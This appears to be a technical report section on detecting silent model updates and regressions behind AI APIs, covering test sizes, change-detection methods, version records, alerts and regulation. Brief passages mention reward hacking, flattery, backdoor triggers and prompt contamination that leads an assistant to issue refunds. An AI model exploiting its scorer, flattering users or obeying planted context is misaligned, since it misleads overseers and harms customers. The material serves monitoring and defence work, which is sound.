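Ordinary software alerts are little help because they usually check for crashes and error messages, and a worse answer still counts as a successful request. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which classifies failures of measurement in AI systems, gives the example of developers who reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had changed its coding style and how it followed instructions, although no monitoring alert had fired. The paper estimates that operators take from 24 hours to several weeks to detect this kind of change, and recommends tracking answer length, similarity to earlier answers,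 and scores on particular tasks.

### How many tasks a regression test needs

A regression test can find a fault before customers do, but small losses of quality require a lot of tasks. Suppose an update lowers the success rate of the online shop's assistant from 80% to 77%. The number of tasks needed for each version is roughly:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

Here p is the success rate and δ is the fall the shop wants to detect. With p = 0.8 and δ = 0.03, the number of tasks needed, n, is 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0009, or about 2,800. Detecting a ten-point fall takes 256 tasks, while detecting a one-point fall takes 25,600.

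The 16 comes from allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, which are both common choices. The difference between two measured success rates has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). To meet both targets, δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors, and 2 × 2.8² is about 16.

The formula assumes that each version gets its own random sample of tasks, that the tasks are independent, and that the shop makes only one comparison. A thousand rewordings of one question about refunds provide far less information than a thousand separate tasks. The formula also treats p as the same for both versions. Using the average of the two rates, 78.5%, raises the answer to 3,000.

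The shop can use fewer tasks by running both versions on the same ones. Tasks that both versions pass or both fail then don't help show which is better, and the number of tasks needed is n ≈ 8d/δ², where d is the share of tasks that only one version passes. If the update breaks 6.5% of the tasks and fixes another 3.5%, d is 10%, δ is 3 percentage points, and the shop needs about 890 tasks. If the two versions' results were unrelated, d would be 32%, and using the same tasks for both would not reduce the number needed.

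A model's answers also vary from run to run, which limits the saving. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which repeated runs of the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. A different answer may not change the score, but if 7% of scores flipped by chance, the shop would need at least 620 tasks to detect a three-point fall.

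An average can also hide changes that cancel out. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring how often two versions choose a different outcome for the same request:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request and g is the outcome, such as answering, refusing, passing the customer to a person or authorising an action. If an update wrongly refuses 20 refunds in 1,000 requests and correctly grants 20 that the old version refused, the success rate stays the same, but D is 4% because 40 outcomes changed. Staff can read those 40 cases. D would miss an update that makes the assistant promise 60 days for returns instead of 30, because both versions answer the request, so *RADE* pairs D with a check of what the answers say. *RADE* also recommends using one fixed set of requests and one fresh set, since customers' questions change.

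*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers use such tests to block a new model until it meets their own standards. This works only if the customer decides when to switch models.

### Detecting a silent change behind an API

Customers often don't decide when the model they use changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that sell API access to models. All nine offered identifiers with a date or version, but only five documented a way to pin a fixed version. The others may leave customers with an alias, a name that the developer can point to a newer model. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in 19 months.

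*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Abraham and Bucknall also found that none of the nine developers gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one described in its safety tests. Customers have to work out from the model's answers whether it has changed. One person did the scoring, although a co-author audited the evidence.

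#### Comparing two sets of answers

One changed answer proves little, because models choose their words partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many answers from the API with many answers from a reference to the same prompts. The reference can be the public weights of an open model, or the same API at an earlier date. For each prompt, the test calculates a distance:

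distance = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two reference answers, b and b′ are two answers from the API, and E is an average over many pairs. The function k counts the positions where two answers have the same token.

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour in one word. The reference always answers "red", while the API answers "red" half the time and "blue" the other half. Two reference answers always match. Two API answers match half the time, as does a pair with one answer from each. The distance is 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, whereas for two identical sources it would average zero. The test then shuffles the answers between the two groups many times, recalculating the distance each time, to see whether chance could explain the result.

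Gao and colleagues tested whether they could detect models altered by watermarking or by quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. They used 25 passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked for ten continuations of each. The test detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of trials, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, though the mildest quantisation was much harder to detect.

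They then audited 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) for four Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers measurably different from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The size of the difference was only moderately related to accuracy on coding tasks, so a difference does not necessarily mean lower quality. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and states that Together did not see the work before publication.

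Ordinary benchmark scores are a weaker check. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that rate limits and costs usually stop auditors from repeating a benchmark often enough to detect that a quantised model has replaced the original.

#### Tracking probabilities

Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token, and record these numbers. The numbers fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, partly because the servers process requests in batches of varying size. The method therefore averages over several requests:

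S = (1/m) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the earlier and later samples, and m is the number of tokens. A large S suggests a change.

Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 slightly altered copies of five small models. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table includes their results and those for a second method, which most of the same researchers published the next year. The costs are for checking one endpoint hourly at GPT-4.1 prices.

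| Method | Year of test | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 2025 | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 2025 | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 2025 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Model Equality Testing with randomness turned down | 2026 | 0.88 | $67 |
| Border inputs | 2026 | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The 2026 tests used more models and a wider range of changes, so only results from the same year are comparable. Log-probability tracking is clearly cheaper than the algebra questions. Its AUC was also slightly higher, but the margins of error overlap.

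The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They had no independent record of the real changes. Two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly. The method also requires the API to return log-probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they reached through the gateway OpenRouter did so.

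The second method needs only the model's answers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token of the answer. They send each short prompt three times at the minimum temperature (the randomness setting) and keep the prompts that produce different answers.

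When two candidate tokens are tied, a prompt sampled at low temperature is very sensitive to small changes in the model. With only these two candidates, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)), where g is the first token's internal score minus the second's and T is the temperature. If an update raises g from 0 to 0.01, that probability rises from 50% to only 50.25% at T = 1, but to 99.995% at T = 0.001, where the model almost stops giving the second answer.

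Three answers to one such prompt would agree by chance a quarter of the time, which would cause frequent false alarms. The researchers therefore combined five prompts and, in live use, counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The endpoints were mostly cheap, so this rate of change may not apply to the leading commercial models.

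#### Fixed questions for resellers

Other tests ask a model to choose a letter, number or colour. Models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own bias towards certain answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the pattern of one-token answers to identify a model, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares a reseller's pattern with that of a trusted endpoint for the same model.

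*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) notes that Model Equality Testing checks only the answers it samples, so passing does not prove that a reseller always serves the right model. A reseller could also begin a conversation with the advertised model and then switch. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tested a way to detect this by giving the official model the same conversation history and comparing the next answers. The method detected 81% of switches for closed models and at least 90% for models the researchers ran themselves, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%.

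#### What API tests leave out

Both studies by Chauvin and colleagues cite Grok's altered prompts as a reason to monitor APIs. But the May and July faults apparently affected only the reply bot on X, so a test of xAI's API would probably have missed both. An API test would also have missed the three faults in Claude Code, because they were in the product's own settings, code and prompt.

The server faults of 2025 reached the API, but at first one of them affected only 0.8% of requests. If faulty servers handled requests at random, a daily check of 15 requests would have an 11% chance of including at least one bad answer. At the worst hour, when the fault affected 16% of requests, the chance would be 93%. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the test prompt, the letter "x", and answer it with the old model.

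A cheap hourly check is best used to trigger a fuller regression test. Customers should read their contracts before testing, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

### What to keep in a version record

An operator who suspects a change needs to know what was running before and after it. The record has to cover everything that shapes an answer, not just the model's name.

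| Part | What to record | What can be rolled back | What cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, host and settings | The choice of model, while someone still serves the old one | A version that every host has retired |
| System prompt | Full text as sent, with author and approver | The text, for new conversations | Bad replies still in open conversations |
| Harness | Release number, settings and remote switches | The release and local settings | Switches the vendor controls; programs it installed |
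| Tools | Descriptions, code versions and permissions | Descriptions, code and permissions | Emails, payments and deletions |
| Retrieval index | Copies of documents and search settings | The whole index, from a saved copy | Memories and decisions based on bad passages |
| Memory state | Entries, with their source and time | The store, from a saved copy | Good memories added since; copies elsewhere |
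| Reward definition | Each signal, its weight and the grader's version | The definition, for future training | Habits in models already trained |
| Training-data batch | Contents, sources, filters and models trained on it | Its use in future training | Its effect on existing weights |

The last two rows are the developer's responsibility, and a shop that buys access through an API will rarely see them.

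The record for each answer should identify the combination of versions that produced it, including the model and the prompt. Otherwise an engineer may restore the old prompt and run it on a model it was never written for.

A complete record of changes makes the cause of a fault quicker to find. If 16 changes have gone live since the last good version, an engineer can test the version halfway through, discard the half that can't contain the fault, and repeat. Four tests are enough if one change caused the problem. This search can fail if two faults overlap, as they did in Claude Code in early April.

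Many teams do not keep version records. In *Promptware Engineering*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should manage prompts as carefully as code. They cite a study of real projects in which developers had documented only 21.9% of prompt changes.

The record should also contain the text the model received, not just the approved file, because the two can differ, as Grok's published and live prompts did. A hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, makes a mismatch easy to spot because any edit changes it. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Replicate identifies models by hash and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can confirm that a model is identical to the one in an earlier test. Replicate was the only company in their sample to offer this.

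Providers eventually retire pinned versions. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until September 10. A customer could have moved to Bedrock for those 143 days, but another host is not a perfect substitute. For example, Microsoft's Azure by default applies a content filter to OpenAI models that OpenAI's API does not apply.

### Gradual rollout, alerts and logs

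In a gradual rollout, an operator gives a new version to a small share of users and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people a bad release can reach. If the operator chooses the users at random, the rollout is also an A/B test, and a busy week or a news story affects both groups.

Ratings give a slow warning at this stage. By the sample-size formula, detecting a rise in thumbs-down ratings from 2% to 2.5% of all ratings takes about 12,500 ratings for each version. If only one answer in 100 gets a rating, that requires 1.25 million answers per version. A shop will never have that much traffic. A large company might have it in an hour, but that hour may include few of the cases that matter, such as old sessions that users reopen after a break.

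Developers can also set alerts on reward scores. A sudden fall suggests a fault, but a rapid rise can be just as worrying. If the reward climbs while an independent measure of quality stays flat or falls, the model may be learning to exploit the scorer. Meta's chatbot showed this pattern when it learned to collect Love reactions. The independent measure should stay out of training, or the model may learn to exploit it too.

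Reward scores are less reliable on live traffic. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that many reward models perform poorly on subjects, difficulty levels or answer formats unlike those in their training. A falling score may therefore mean that customers are asking different questions, rather than that the model has changed. Scoring the old and new versions on the same questions helps to distinguish the two. For feedback poisoning, the source of the ratings matters more than their average, so alerts should be triggered by a burst of ratings from a few accounts or on one obscure subject.

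Logs of where the context came from are more useful for investigating prompt contamination. For each answer, the harness can record which documents, memories and tool results it loaded, who supplied them and what action followed. If the shop's assistant starts recommending an unfamiliar courier, an engineer can search for a source that the bad answers share. The log needs a copy of any outside text because a web page can be changed after the attack. Those copies will contain customers' messages, so the shop has to restrict access to them and decide when to delete them.

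The harness can use the same log for alerts. A refund issued soon after the assistant reads a stranger's ticket deserves more scrutiny than one an employee requested. But in a support queue, nearly every legitimate refund follows a customer's ticket, so the alert would need another sign, such as an unusual amount.

### Faults that get past the checks

A large test can miss a fault with a rare trigger. If a fault appears in one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 typical requests has a 9.5% chance of including it. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 30,000 requests. A backdoor with a secret trigger is harder to detect, because an ordinary test would almost never contain the trigger. A customer might detect altered weights by testing the API, but not if it took its first sample after the attack.

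Faults that people like, such as ChatGPT's flattery, do not produce bad ratings. A shop assistant that grants every refund would probably please customers too. To detect these faults, the operator has to decide in advance what to measure, such as accuracy or money paid out in error.

Tests that compare each version only with the previous one can miss slow drift. If every update lowers the success rate by half a percentage point, a standard test would need over 100,000 tasks to detect a single drop, yet after six updates the rate has fallen by three points. Comparing each new version with a fixed baseline from months earlier can detect this cumulative decline. The operator should save the baseline's answers, since the provider may retire that model before later comparisons.

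Checking more often or tracking more measures produces more false alarms. An hourly test with a 1% false-alarm rate goes off about 88 times a year when nothing has changed. A regression suite with 50 independent measures, each with the usual 5% false-alarm rate, has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm per release. Staff may then learn to ignore the alarms. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more small changes, unless the operator also runs more test tasks.

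Even a correct alarm may come too late to prevent harm. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, describe an agent's expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times how far its effects spread. They argue mathematically that detection and rollback cannot replace prevention when the harm is irreversible.

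The proof assumes that no review can stop the irreversible action, and much of the conclusion follows from that assumption. The numbers are also illustrative. The argument still applies to an agent that acts within seconds, before anyone reads an alert. The assumption fails if an employee has to approve each large refund, because the employee can stop the payment before it is made. A monitor that reports a refund afterwards can only prevent later ones.

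### What guidance and rules require

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) adapts NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for developers of large models and reproduces its main points. Under these points, organisations should have procedures to respond to and recover from unforeseen risks, and should assign people to override or switch off a system that behaves contrary to its intended use. They should also document their response and recovery plans and monitor them regularly. The points do not specify a test size or a deadline for detecting a fault.

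Guidance of this kind lags somewhat behind the technology. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that organisations developed most AI risk standards for narrow systems, before general-purpose models appeared.

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties on documentation, transparency and monitoring after release, and a code of practice for general-purpose models adds detail on monitoring and reporting updates. Abraham and Bucknall object that these rules often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial" without clearly defining either word. The European Commission suggests a threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning, and changing a system prompt involves no training.

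They propose three triggers instead. A large change in capability or refusals would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. If a component changed, such as the system prompt, search system, tools or computing budget, the company would have to log and disclose the change by a deadline. They offer their thresholds only as examples, and concede that companies might tune their models to the chosen tests while behaviour changes in ways those tests don't measure.

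The component trigger would have covered Claude Code's word limits and probably its lower default effort. It might have missed the caching bug, because Anthropic could reasonably have logged the intended change as having no effect on answers.
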